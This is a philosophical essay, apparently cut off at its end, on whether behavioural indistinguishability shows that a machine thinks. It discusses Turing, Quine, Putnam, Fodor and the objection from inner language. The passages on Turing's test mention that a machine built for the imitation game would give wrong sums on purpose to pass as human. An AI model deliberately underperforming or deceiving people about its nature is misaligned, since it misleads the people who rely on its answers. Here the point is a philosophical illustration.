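# Does a machine that behaves exactly like a person think? Quine's answer and the objection from inner language

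## The question, and what "behaves like a person" can mean

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that behaves exactly like a person also thinks. Some hold that behaviour is our only evidence of thought in other people or machines, so we have as much reason to say that such a machine thinks as to say that another person does. Others hold that thinking goes on behind the behaviour, so a machine could behave exactly like a person without thinking. They disagree about what the machine would lack. The usual answer is consciousness, but another is a silent inner language in which a thinker puts thoughts together before speaking.

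W. V. Quine (1908–2000), a logician and philosopher at Harvard, held that intelligence comes in degrees and that no sharp line separates thinking from computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he is best known for his arguments against Logical Empiricism, a movement that relied on dividing truths of meaning from truths of fact. He also saw no sharp boundary between philosophy and empirical science, which is partly why he approached questions about the mind by asking what anyone could observe.

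### From Descartes to the imitation game

The question is much older than computers. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines with human bodies that copied human actions as closely as possible, and claimed that two tests would still distinguish them from people.

Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, such as one that asks what you want when touched in one place and cries out that it is hurt when touched in another. But he thought no machine could arrange words in varied ways to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. His second test concerned action in general. A machine might do some tasks better than people, as a clock keeps time better, but it would fail at others, and the failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and without knowledge. Descartes argued that reason is a universal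 instrument, usable on every occasion, while a mechanism needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life.

Descartes cared about whether signs were used fittingly, not whether they were spoken. Parrots and magpies can pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf invent signs and make themselves understood.

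Descartes made two claims here, and he needed both. He held that fitting conversation is the mark of a mind, and he predicted that no machine would ever manage it. If a machine did, anyone who had accepted both claims would have to give one up, and much of the later argument is about which one.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing challenged the forecast by pointing out that a digital computer needs only a new table of instructions for a new task, not new parts. Given enough storage and speed, one such computer can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. This removes Descartes's reason for thinking that a mechanism must run out of arrangements, although it does not show that anybody can write the instructions for human conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* cites archival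 evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote the paper.

Turing based his test on a guessing game he called the imitation game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and exchanges typed messages with them. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. On the usual reading, the machine has to pass for a human being rather than a woman.

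Turing proposed the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which is absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion. With the game, he could ask the more definite question of whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well at it.

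Typing hides looks and voices and lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a small chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, claiming no gift for poetry. Asked for the sum, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

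Turing thought a machine could fail his test and still think, since it might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He was interested in what to say about a machine that passes. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Those figures are a forecast, though people often mistake them for the pass mark. A stricter examiner could ask for more time and better judges without changing the idea of the test.

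### The objection from consciousness

The most lasting objection that Turing considered came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had done so. He added that a machine could easily be made to signal a feeling without having one.

Turing begins his reply with the most extreme form of the objection. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. In practice, people instead follow what Turing called a polite convention that everyone thinks.

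Turing then described an oral examination in which a candidate is questioned about a sonnet the candidate has written. Its first line compares someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate says that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the candidate answers that it would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to Christmas, which is a winter's day, and the candidate replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Teachers use this kind of questioning to find out whether a pupil has understood something or has learned it parrot-fashion. He doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it kept up answers of that quality.

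So Turing's reply is an argument from parity. A machine that did this well would give people the same grounds for crediting it with thought that they have for crediting each other. The argument does not prove that the machine feels anything, and Turing did not say that it did. He accepted that there is some mystery about consciousness and denied only that we must solve it before answering his question.

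W. Mays, a philosopher at Turing's university in Manchester, was not persuaded. In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), he accepted that there are private psychological events, based on his own and other people's introspection. A machine might duplicate everything a person does outwardly, but if it said it had toothache, Mays wrote, its hearers would not take the words as they would from a human being, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

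Mays also denied that Turing had left Jefferson with only two options, accepting the imitation game or accepting solipsism, since a person can be directly aware of his or her own states and still know other minds indirectly. This seems right. A neighbour has the same kind of body and history as the person judging, and those may be reasons to credit the neighbour with thought that don't apply to a machine. But a critic who takes this line has to explain why flesh or upbringing should matter to thinking, and introspection is not much help, since it acquaints each person with only one case.

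His other complaint was that Turing confused a result with the way of reaching it. Someone who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin into the racing page has not exercised judgement. The example is weaker than it looks, because the pin works once, while the imitation game requires good answers to one unforeseen question after another. He is still right that two processes can produce the same output and have little else in common, and this can happen without luck.

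Part of the disagreement comes from the word "thinking". Mays assumed that thinking is bound up with feeling and willing, so that something without feelings cannot think in the ordinary sense. But whether a machine thinks (reasons, understands, and believes things) is a separate question from whether it is conscious (whether being that machine feels like anything). A person may wake up with the solution to a problem without having experienced working it out, and a creature might feel pain while reasoning about very little. Showing that a machine feels nothing therefore does not show that it doesn't think, unless thinking requires feeling, a premise Mays asserted more than he argued for. The objection from inner language does not need this premise, because a silent code could operate without anyone being aware of it.

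### How much behaviour, and how much of it observed

"Behaves exactly like a person" is vague until someone says which behaviour. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad arranged the possibilities in a hierarchy, in which each full level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What matches a human being | What may still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t1, "toy" | Some fragment of ability, such as playing chess | Nearly everything else |
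| T2, typed conversation | Everything a person can do by exchanging written words | Dealings with physical things; the inside |
| T3, full bodily performance | Everything a person can do in the world, talk included | The inside |
| T4, internal function | The workings of the nervous system as well, so that parts would be interchangeable | The material |
| T5, physical identity | Every physical respect | Nothing physical |

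Turing's game is at T2. Harnad thought that level too narrow, since people do much more than exchange words, and even a pen-pal may enclose a photograph and ask for an opinion of it. He regarded T3 as the decisive level and supported this with a thought experiment in which you learn that nine people who have been your friends for forty years are all man-made. Three match people only in performance, three also in internal function, and three down to the molecules. Harnad asked which of them you could safely deprive of their civil rights, and his answer was none. That answer is good evidence about how people would and perhaps should treat such friends, but weaker evidence about whether the friends have minds, because someone who was merely being cautious would give the same answer, and Harnad himself insisted that no test at any level guarantees a mind.

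The objection from inner language applies to machines at T2 and T3. A machine that matches people in conversation (T2), or in everything they do with their bodies (T3), might still have no inner language. A machine at T4 also has the same internal workings as a person. If having an inner language depends only on those workings, the machine has one too, and the objection doesn't apply.

The dispute assumes that the machine and a person are behaviourally indistinguishable, meaning that nothing they say or do within a stated range of tests tells them apart. The range has to be stated because a machine might pass for human in five minutes with a tired judge but fail in an hour with an expert. The machine does not have to say word for word what a particular person would have said. Since people differ, it only has to respond as a person might.

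What a being would do also goes beyond what observers have seen it do. A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way if a certain thing happens, whether or not it ever does. Glass is brittle even if nothing ever strikes it. Similarly, a speaker is ready to answer an enormous number of questions that nobody will ever ask. Any real test samples only some of the questions a speaker could answer, so two beings who match on every question so far may differ on the next. Matching in all dispositions is therefore a far stronger condition than matching in observed behavior. Harnad had something like this in mind when he wrote that fooling the judges in one session counts for nothing, and that a successful candidate must have the capacity to keep up a correspondence for a lifetime. Nobody can observe all of such a capacity, so examiners observe a sample and infer the rest, as they do when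 they judge people.

### What behaviour could establish

Even when the level and the range are clear, the claim that behaviour establishes thought can mean quite different things.

The strictest version of the claim is that behaving exactly like a person logically guarantees thought, so we cannot coherently describe a case in which something behaves that way and does not think. A single counterexample would refute this, even if nobody could build it. The best-known attempt is the American philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which finds every reply in a store of ready-made conversations.

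A more modest claim is that behaviour is strong evidence of thought, though later discoveries could overturn it. James Moor, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the example of a machine that passes the test but turns out to have been controlled remotely by a hidden person. We would then withdraw the conclusion that the machine thinks. On this reading, long sessions with many skilled judges are better evidence than one short session with an inexpert judge. A reason to believe that unthinking things that pass the test are common or easy to make would weaken the claim, but a far-fetched example of one would do little to weaken it.

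The claim may instead be about language. On this reading, once machines behave like this, people will apply the word "think" to them, and no further fact remains to be settled. Turing came close to this when he predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Mays replied that if the issue were only how English would be used in the year 2000, there would be no problem to discuss. Both have a point. People may extend a word to new cases because they have found that the cases are alike or because they have stopped caring about a difference, and the change in usage does not by itself show which has happened.

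Turing's paper fits the second reading best. He said he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, which would be an odd thing to admit if he believed he had a logical guarantee. The argument from parity also concerns the grounds for a judgement. But his prediction about how words would be used shows that he was also drawn to the third reading.

The difference between a guarantee and evidence also separates two doctrines called behaviourism. Behaviourism about evidence holds that observable behaviour is the only public evidence about minds and meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism* gives an example. If a man would behave the same way whether he believed it was raining or believed it was not, nobody has grounds for attributing one belief to him rather than the other. Behaviourism about the nature of mind goes further and holds that having a mind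 consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, to believe that one has a dental appointment at two is just to have a set of tendencies, such as turning up at the dentist's at two. The standard objection is that people with that belief turn up only if they also want to keep the appointment, and wanting is another state of mind that also needs explaining.

The second doctrine does not follow from the first, though the inference is easy to make. A doctor may have only symptoms as evidence and still be right that the disease is something other than the symptoms.

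Quine called himself a behaviourist. Verhaegh, in *The Behaviorisms of Skinner and Quine*, traces this to a psychology course at Oberlin College in 1929–30, where Quine read John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism in psychology. Quine's mature view is mainly the doctrine about evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his behaviourism was a matter of method, and he never aimed to define mental terms strictly by observable behaviour. He identified mental states with states of the body. This kind of behaviourist can treat a machine's conversation as evidence that it thinks and still allow that its inner states may be quite unlike a person's.

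## What Quine said about thinking machines

Quine discussed thinking machines in *Quine* (1994), an interview with Bradley Edmister and Michael O'Shea in the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. He said he had no satisfactory criterion of thinking, but that computers already think remarkably well, judging by their output. He called intelligence "a matter of degree". He also doubted that a machine could ever pass the Turing test, because human behaviour draws on a whole lifetime and a culture.

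Quine was impressed by what computers produce and held that they think rather well by one measure. He could consistently also hold that no careful judge will ever mistake one for a human being, because the imitation game measures how closely a machine resembles a person, not how well it thinks. Turing's machine, for example, had to get sums wrong on purpose to pass as a person.

His praise for computers also depended on judging them by output, and he didn't claim that thinking consists in output. Judging by output fits his behaviourism about evidence, and since he admitted to having no criterion of thinking, he could hardly define it. Edmister and O'Shea mentioned the motto of Quine's book *Pursuit of Truth*, "Save the surface and you save all", which he had borrowed from a paint company. Quine identified mental states with bodily states, many of which lie well beneath the surface, so the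 motto is not good evidence that he thought only the surface matters to having a mind.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar verdict on computers for a different reason. In a 1995 passage reproduced in *Will AI Succeed?*, he wrote that computers had been thinking "in smaller or bigger ways" for 35 years. His reason was that programs could simulate, at the level of symbols, the processes that people use when they think. The objection that very different processes can produce the same output defeats Quine's remark about output, but it doesn't defeat Simon's verdict if he was right about the simulation.

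### The obstacle to passing

Turing's imaginary examination about the sonnet illustrates what people learn from a lifetime in a culture. The candidate needs to know something about cold weather and compliments, and it helps to have heard of Dickens. A judge could also ask what a wet sleeve feels like, or why it might be awkward to meet one's dentist on a beach. People pick up such things without studying them, but somebody would have to put them all into the machine.

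The contests of the time gave Quine little reason for optimism. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Stuart Shieber (1994) reported on the first Loebner prize competition, which pitted programs against human judges. The organisers had realised early on that no program had any chance of passing the test as Turing described it. Shieber, who like Quine was at Harvard, thought even a restricted contest was inappropriate given the state of the technology.

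But such an obstacle is practical, and it would disappear if someone found a way to give a machine the background that people have. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) had already imagined one way in *Robots*. His robot is as helpless at "birth" as a baby and acquires human culture by growing up among people. Nobody in 1994 could build such a robot, but if somebody did, it would have both a lifetime and a culture.

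Quine's doubt about the test is compatible with the claim that nothing in principle limits how closely a machine can imitate human behaviour. That claim is a reconstruction from his published work, not a quotation, but it fits his view of the mind well. If mental states are states of the body, then a human being is a physical system that produces human behaviour, and it is hard to see why another physical system could not do the same.

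Some people think there is a limit to how much human behaviour a machine can produce. In Douglas Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a dialogue between three students, the physics student Chris is convinced there are things a computer "will never, ever be able to do". For this to be more than a forecast about engineering, Chris would need to name a human behaviour that no machine could produce and explain why. Descartes argued that no machine could converse as people do, but his explanation depended on a view of machines that computers have made obsolete.

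The no-ceiling claim is nearly trivial if a human body that scientists had assembled cell by cell counts as a machine. It is harder to defend for digital computers, because it assumes that a program can reproduce what the brain does closely enough for the behaviour to match. Turing had considered the objection that a nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in steps, and he answered that the judge in the imitation game could not exploit the difference. This seems a good answer for typed conversation, but it doesn't show that every other difference between brains and computers is equally harmless.

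If machines can get as close to matching a person as we like, then for any fixed set of tests, some machine will be close enough to pass as a person on all of them. So it hardly matters here if "no limit" only means that each machine could be improved, while none ever quite matches a person.

### The missing premise

A critic might object that a machine could say all the right things and still lack the silent inner language in which people think. One can reply, drawing on Quine's views, that rationality comes in degrees and that machines can imitate people without limit. Wherever the critic draws a line, a better machine could behave like something on the other side of it.

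This reply has a gap, because the degree view and the no-ceiling claim don't imply that a machine thinks more as it behaves more like a person. The degree view is only that there can be more or less thinking, and the no-ceiling claim is only that a machine can get as close as we like to human behaviour.

The table illustrates the gap with four cases, each given an invented score out of 100. A pocket calculator matches people only at arithmetic. A chess program plays only one game, but plays it better than any person. A fluent talker can converse about anything but sometimes reveals that it is a machine. The fourth case is a person. According to the no-ceiling claim, engineers could in principle improve the talker until no test within some agreed range could distinguish it from the person.

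| | Match with a person's behaviour | Thinking, if behaviour alone fixes it | Thinking, if it also needs something these machines lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket calculator | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess program | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fluent talker | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Improved talker | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Person | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A philosopher who prefers the last column can accept everything in the first column. They can also accept the degree view, since they might give an infant 20 and a dog 10. They might even say that some creatures have richer inner languages than others. But they deny the premise that the reply needs, which is that two beings whose behaviour matches must think to the same degree.

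The dispute is about whether a machine that imitates our behaviour is more like a photograph of an orchestra or a recording of one. Both can be improved without limit. Improving the recording brings its sound closer to the orchestra's, but the photograph will never make a sound however sharp it gets, even though loudness comes in degrees.

(The single scale is also too simple. The chess program is narrower than the talker but far better at chess than most people are at anything. Someone who cares about range will rank the four cases differently from someone who cares about peak performance, and "a matter of degree" doesn't say which of these to measure.)

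One way to supply the missing premise is to make it a definition. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes the orthodox interpretation of Turing's test as the claim that a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human being's. This closes the gap, but critics will reply that "thinks" no longer means what they were asking about. Harnad made this complaint in a commentary on Turing's 1950 paper. He wrote that Turing starts with an equivocation by asking whether machines can think and then considering whether they can do what thinkers do. We can observe what a machine does, but for Harnad thinking is an internal state.

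The British philosopher Michael Dummett, quoted by Ned Block in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gave a more careful version, which concerns what we are entitled to say. He imagined a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language. Dummett held that we could attribute to the robot an implicit knowledge of what the language means "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block thought this contained an important grain of truth but didn't accept it as it stands.

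Quine can more easily use something like Dummett's version than the definition. Without a criterion of thinking, he can't say that matching behaviour amounts to thinking, but he can fall back on Turing's argument from parity and ask the critic what evidence we have about each other besides behaviour. The reply from degrees and imitation is therefore much weaker than it first looks, but it still requires anyone who defends the position in the last column of the table to say what the extra ingredient is and why we should believe that people have it and the improved talker doesn't.

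### Whether a pocket calculator thinks a little

The degree view also has a problem with very simple things. If there is no sharp line between thinking and computing, it seems that a pocket calculator must think a little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence* describes how the same question then arises for insects, then bacteria, and then even water, which might seem to show ingenuity in finding its way downhill.

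Larry Hauser and William Rapaport's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005) contains an exchange from a philosophy meeting in Chicago in 1991. Hauser, a philosopher, accepted the conclusion that most people find absurd. His argument, about a calculator he called Cal, has two premises:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.

It follows that Cal thinks. Each premise sounds obvious, but anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of them. They usually deny that Cal really calculates, because real calculation needs some further ingredient. Hauser tested each proposed ingredient by applying it to people as well, and rejected it if it implied that people don't think or that we can't tell whether they do.

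Quine used this test to argue against requiring that a thinking machine be conscious, since nobody can check whether anyone or anything else is conscious. He treated free will similarly. If our evidence for it is introspection, we can't know that anyone else has it, and without introspection we can't even be sure that we have it ourselves.

The demand that symbols mean something to the machine was harder to dismiss. The philosopher Fred Dretske had argued that a person's word "dog" is about dogs because of its causal links to actual dogs, which a computer's symbol lacks. Hauser pointed out that someone blind from birth can still talk about red, and that Helen Keller's books were full of words for things she could neither see nor hear. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody perceives a number. Hauser thought that if the ability to count events is enough, Cal might qualify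 by counting its own key presses. Rapaport, a computer scientist, replied that an ordinary calculator can't count its key presses, but that it does link the numerals on its buttons and display to internal data, which is enough for a weak kind of meaning.

The last demand was that a thinker should have many connected abilities, which seems to rule out Cal but not people. Hauser answered with a laptop called Sparky, which can run many programs and is now running Cal's procedure for addition. It would be odd to say that Sparky adds and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can do other things. This is a good point about adding but is less convincing about thinking, since word processing and spreadsheets don't obviously make Sparky a better candidate for thinking than Cal. As Rapaport noted, Sparky's programs are unrelated to each other.

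A weakness in Hauser's whole strategy is that the evidence we use to judge whether something thinks might differ from what thinking is, as symptoms differ from a disease. He argued that we can't be relying on consciousness to make that judgment, because we don't seriously doubt that other people think, yet we can't check whether they are conscious. His test is good at finding bad evidence, but to support a claim about what thinking requires, he needs something like the premise missing from the reply to inner language.

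Rapaport objected instead that the word "thinking" covers a range of meanings. In the minimal sense, anything with at least one mental ability thinks, so Cal does. The maximal sense requires all or most mental abilities, which Rapaport roughly equated with passing the Turing test. Cal doesn't think in that sense, because it does not know what adding is and can neither set itself a problem nor interpret the answer. Hauser's argument is therefore sound but unexciting in the minimal sense, and its first premise is false in the more interesting maximal sense. Rapaport concluded that thinking comes in degrees, with people at one end of the spectrum and calculators nearer the other.

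Hauser replied that this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. If thinking comes in degrees, then Cal does the same thing people do, only much less of it. He added that if thinking in our sense requires being able to pass the Turing test, then his cat doesn't do it, which seems a lot to accept just to deny that Cal thinks in our sense.

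Hauser seems right about this, and his point applies to Quine as well as to Rapaport. Anyone who says that intelligence is a matter of degree should expect to find traces of it in unlikely places. This is less embarrassing than it sounds, because Cal might have a trace of what thinkers have without being a thinker. Similarly, a glass contains water, but we can say it isn't a lake without knowing how many litres make one.

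Rapaport then asked how far down the scale one can go. He imagined MiniCal, which can only add 2 and 3. Below that he put a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, an example he credited to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Then came encyclopedias and books of mathematical tables. He was tempted to say a boundary lies somewhere in this series, perhaps between physical devices that carry out a procedure and things that merely have text on them.

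That suggestion should worry anyone who wants to measure thinking by output alone, because MiniCal and the cardboard give the same answer to the same question. One could reply that the cardboard doesn't give answers at all, since somebody has to turn it over, and this may be enough to save the behavioural measure here. But Rapaport, who was sympathetic to the degree view, drew the boundary where he did because of how the answer is produced.

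### Putnam's decision

In the 1964 paper, Putnam asked whether robots could be conscious, using the word broadly to cover thoughts and attitudes as well as feelings. He doubted that there was any fact to find. His main example was a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws hold for both and the simplest explanation of their behaviour uses the same psychological states. Oscar's states may have a very different physical basis. For example, a certain electronic switch being on might correspond to the brain state of a person who sees something red.

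Putnam thought that the familiar arguments against Oscar were bad. One is that a robot is like a gramophone record, so when the robot makes a joke, we are really enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam agreed that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were just a library of routines the programmer had worked out beforehand. But a robot that learns could invent a joke the programmer never thought of. Another argument is that a robot has no character of its own, because an engineer could reprogram it to behave the opposite way. Putnam replied that a surgeon might one day turn a criminal into a good citizen, and that if the patient could still learn and change, nobody should call the result a monster.

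These arguments also share a flaw. They rely on robots being artefacts whose designers settled their behaviour in advance. Suppose we discovered that superior beings had designed us and foreseen everything we would ever say. We would be astonished, but we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious.

Putnam thought the arguments in Oscar's favour also failed. One treats words like "anger" and "pain" as terms in a rough theory of behaviour that everyone implicitly accepts. Since the theory is as true of Oscar as of us, the words would apply to him in the same sense. Putnam objected that theories can turn out to be false. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. If "pain" were a word of that kind, someone with a bad toothache would have to admit that pain might not exist. People also use these words to report how they feel, and such reports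 are not hypotheses.

In Putnam's own argument, Oscar and his fellow robots build machines called ROBOTS, which they regard as mere machines. A robot philosopher concludes that ROBOTS may or may not have real sensations, and that no robot can ever know. Putnam thought it clear to us that this philosopher is confused, because the robots already have a full physical and psychological description of the ROBOTS and there is nothing further to find out. He argued that we are in exactly the same position with robots, so whether they are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, it is neither true nor false that they are conscious. Putnam preferred to include them, because discriminating by the hardness of someone's body parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

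The step from ROBOTS to robots is less secure than Putnam suggested. It is clear that the robot philosopher has no hidden fact to worry about only to someone who already thinks there is none about robots. Someone who believes that Oscar either feels something or doesn't will say the same about the ROBOTS, and will see no confusion in the philosopher's worry. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at the same symposium, thought Putnam too ready to give robots the vote, but didn't doubt that we might "helplessly" accept such a robot if we met one.

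Still, Putnam's proposal suits someone in Quine's position. If we have no satisfactory criterion of thinking, our existing use of the word may not settle what to say about a perfect imitator. We could then adopt the missing premise as a policy, and agree to say that if something behaves like a person, it thinks as a person does. We would have to defend the policy by showing that it is fair and useful, not by showing what is going on inside the machine.

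The two views differ about intermediate cases. Acceptance into a linguistic community seems to be yes or no, while on the degree view some things could think a little. Putnam himself mentioned such a case, the mechanical mice that the engineer Claude Shannon built to model a theory of learning. The mice obey psychological laws, so they have a psychology in Putnam's sense, but he thought nobody would call them conscious.

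Oscar is also a more favourable case than the machine in Quine's dispute, because he matches people in the organisation of his psychological states as well as in what he says and does. If people think in an inner language, and the best psychological account of them includes it, Oscar has one too. A critic could therefore vote to admit Oscar and still refuse a machine that only matched our behaviour.

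## The argument from inner language, and the reply in Quine's papers

Suppose a woman sits silent and still for half a minute while she multiplies 17 by 24 in her head. Twenty seventeens are 340, four more are 68, and the total is 408. An observer can't tell whether she is calculating or daydreaming. If someone asks her afterwards what she was doing, she may well say that she was talking to herself.

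Cases like this make it natural to suppose that thinking is a kind of silent talk, and that what we hear from other people is only its outward sign. A critic can turn the idea into an argument against crediting a machine with thought because of how it behaves:

1. All thinking takes place in an inner language, so a being without one doesn't think.
2. Two beings could behave in exactly the same way even if only one of them had an inner language.
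3. Therefore, behaviour cannot establish that a being thinks.

The silent sum doesn't support the second premise, because the woman and the daydreamer match only in what they happen to do during that half minute. Their dispositions differ even if nobody interrupts them. If somebody did and asked for the total so far, she would say "340" and the daydreamer would say "What total?" The machine in this dispute has all the dispositions of a person. To support the second premise, the critic needs an example of two beings who would respond alike to every interruption, one with an inner language and one without.

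The conclusion also follows only if "establish" means "guarantee". To show that behaviour isn't even good evidence of thought, the critic would have to add that beings without an inner language are reasonably likely to behave like people, a much bolder claim than that they could do so.

### Inner speech and the language of thought

Whether the premises are plausible depends on what "inner language" means. It could mean the inner speech the woman reports, which is talking silently to oneself in English or another natural language. The second premise is then easy to accept, because people answer most questions without rehearsing the answer first, and it is hard to see why a machine would have to. The first premise is the problem. A toddler with no words yet can work out how to reach a biscuit, and adults sometimes know what they mean before they find the word. Some people also report little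 or no inner speech. Unless thinking stops whenever inner speech does, it doesn't take place only in inner speech.

The critic could instead mean a language of thought, an inner code distinct from any spoken language. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for one in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor began with the psychology of the time. The only theories of decision-making he found even remotely plausible describe a person as working through the options, their likely results, and how much those results are worth. That is a computation, and a computation needs symbols to operate on. The symbols can't be English words, because infants and animals also make decisions.

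Fodor also argued from how children learn a first language. He thought that to learn what "dog" means, a child must guess which things the word applies to and then test the guess. The child has to frame the guess in some language, and it can't be the one the child is still learning. If the child had to learn that language too, the problem would arise again, so Fodor concluded that the inner code is innate. This seems to imply that we are born with the means to think about carburettors, which is one reason many philosophers have resisted his conclusion.

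The argument from computation is harder to dismiss. It gives the first premise some real support but makes the second harder to defend. Fodor inferred an inner code from what people and animals can do. If our abilities are evidence that we compute in such a code, then the same abilities in a machine are evidence that it does too. The critic can reply that the machine might do these things without a code. That may be true, but the more plausible it is, the less reason our own abilities give us to think that we have one. Evidence from brains could decide the matter, but the critic's case would then depend on that evidence.

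The critic has a more awkward problem if the machine is a digital computer, because such a machine plainly has an inner code. Fodor used the illustration of a computer that exchanges messages with its users in one language and does its internal work in another, with a program that translates between them. Having a machine code isn't the same as having thoughts, since the code is about memory addresses and operations, not dogs or dentists. But the critic can no longer say that the machine lacks an inner language, and has to object instead that its symbols don't mean anything to it. John Searle made that objection with the Chinese room.

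I suspect the argument from inner language persuades people because they switch between its two versions without noticing that neither has two strong premises. Fodor's reasons support the first premise, while the second seems plausible because a machine could obviously do without inner speech.

### What Quine kept of Watson

Quine's paper "Mind and Verbal Dispositions" (1975) opens with a proposal from John B. Watson, whose behaviourism Quine had taken up as a student. Watson held that most thought is silent, incipient speech. On this view, the woman doing her sum is behaving after all, but on too small a scale for us to notice. Otis (1920) quotes Watson's remark that the muscles of a man sitting motionless at his desk may be more active than if he were playing tennis. Watson meant mainly the muscles of the larynx and tongue.

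If Watson was right, an inner language is a kind of behaviour, and an observer with good enough instruments could detect it. Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, described unpublished experiments by a colleague, Lashley, who recorded people's tongue movements. When a subject whispered a sentence and then only thought it, the two tracings matched except in size. But when Lashley gave the subject other work before asking them to think the sentence, he found no obvious match. So the tongue may sometimes repeat the movements of a sentence that a person has just whispered, but this does not show that thinking consists of such movements.

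Watson had retreated by then. He denied that he had ever held that thinking is merely the action of language mechanisms, and said he had given that impression by overstating things for elementary students. He now wrote that a man "thinks with his whole body". People who have lost their larynx still think, and Watson was convinced that deaf people who sign do their silent thinking with their fingers and hands.

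The psychologist Edward Titchener asked how a behaviourist could know that thinking exists, since nobody can observe it directly. Watson answered that we can infer it. He imagined handing a friend a gold cigarette case that opens only by a secret spring. The friend fumbles with it for two minutes without opening it, then goes into an empty room and comes out half an hour later with the case open and undamaged. We can reasonably infer that the fumbling continued in the room. Likewise, if you ask someone how losing both arms would affect their life, and they sit still for an hour and then give a full answer, something must have happened during that hour.

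Watson has good reason to infer that something went on, but his conclusion about what it was is less secure. The friend might have sat in the empty room, worked out where a spring would have to be, and pressed it once. The open case shows that the friend solved the problem, but not how. A critic with an inner language in mind will say the same about the hour of silence.

Quine kept the idea that thinking is something a body does, but he didn't need Watson's claim that it consists of muscle movements. He agreed that we get our words for thinking from what we can observe, and he thought that whatever accompanies our words inwardly makes no difference to whether we share a language. Kemp (2017), in *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony*, quotes the 1975 paper on the old fantasy that you and I see colours oppositely, so that your red is my green. If we both apply "red" to the same things,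 Quine wrote, then for communication "it is a matter of indifference." One could say much the same about inner speech. Two people may do the sum with different silent accompaniments, or none, and mean the same by "408".

Quine (1997) returned to the subject in his late eighties in *The Flowering of Thought in Language*, a six-page paper in a volume from a conference at Reading. But he gave one of his most detailed accounts of the mind in his Stanford lectures of February 1980, where he explained what he put in place of the muscles.

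### States of nerves and their symptoms

In those lectures, *Science and Sensibilia*, Quine (1980) compared mental states with solubility in water. Solubility depends on a substance's microscopic structure, which scientists came to understand only in modern times. Until then, people recognised solubility by its symptom, which is that soluble things dissolve when immersed. Quine thought that behaviour is likewise a symptom of a mental state, and that it lets us say which state we mean before anyone knows how the state works. He held that the state itself is "a state of nerves", not a pattern of behaviour. A sugar lump that never gets wet is still soluble, and Quine accepted that awareness can be present without any behaviour to show it.

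Quine understood dispositions in the same way. For him, the disposition of the woman in the middle of her sum to say "340" if somebody asks is a physical condition she is in, whether or not anybody asks. Closer To Truth's *Quine’s Naturalized Mind and the Demoted Phenomenal* describes how the 1975 paper goes from there to the identity theory of mind. If mental states are dispositions, and dispositions are physiological states, then "mental states are states of the body." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* puts the theory in terms of the brain, so that an experience of pain is a brain process and doesn't merely accompany one.

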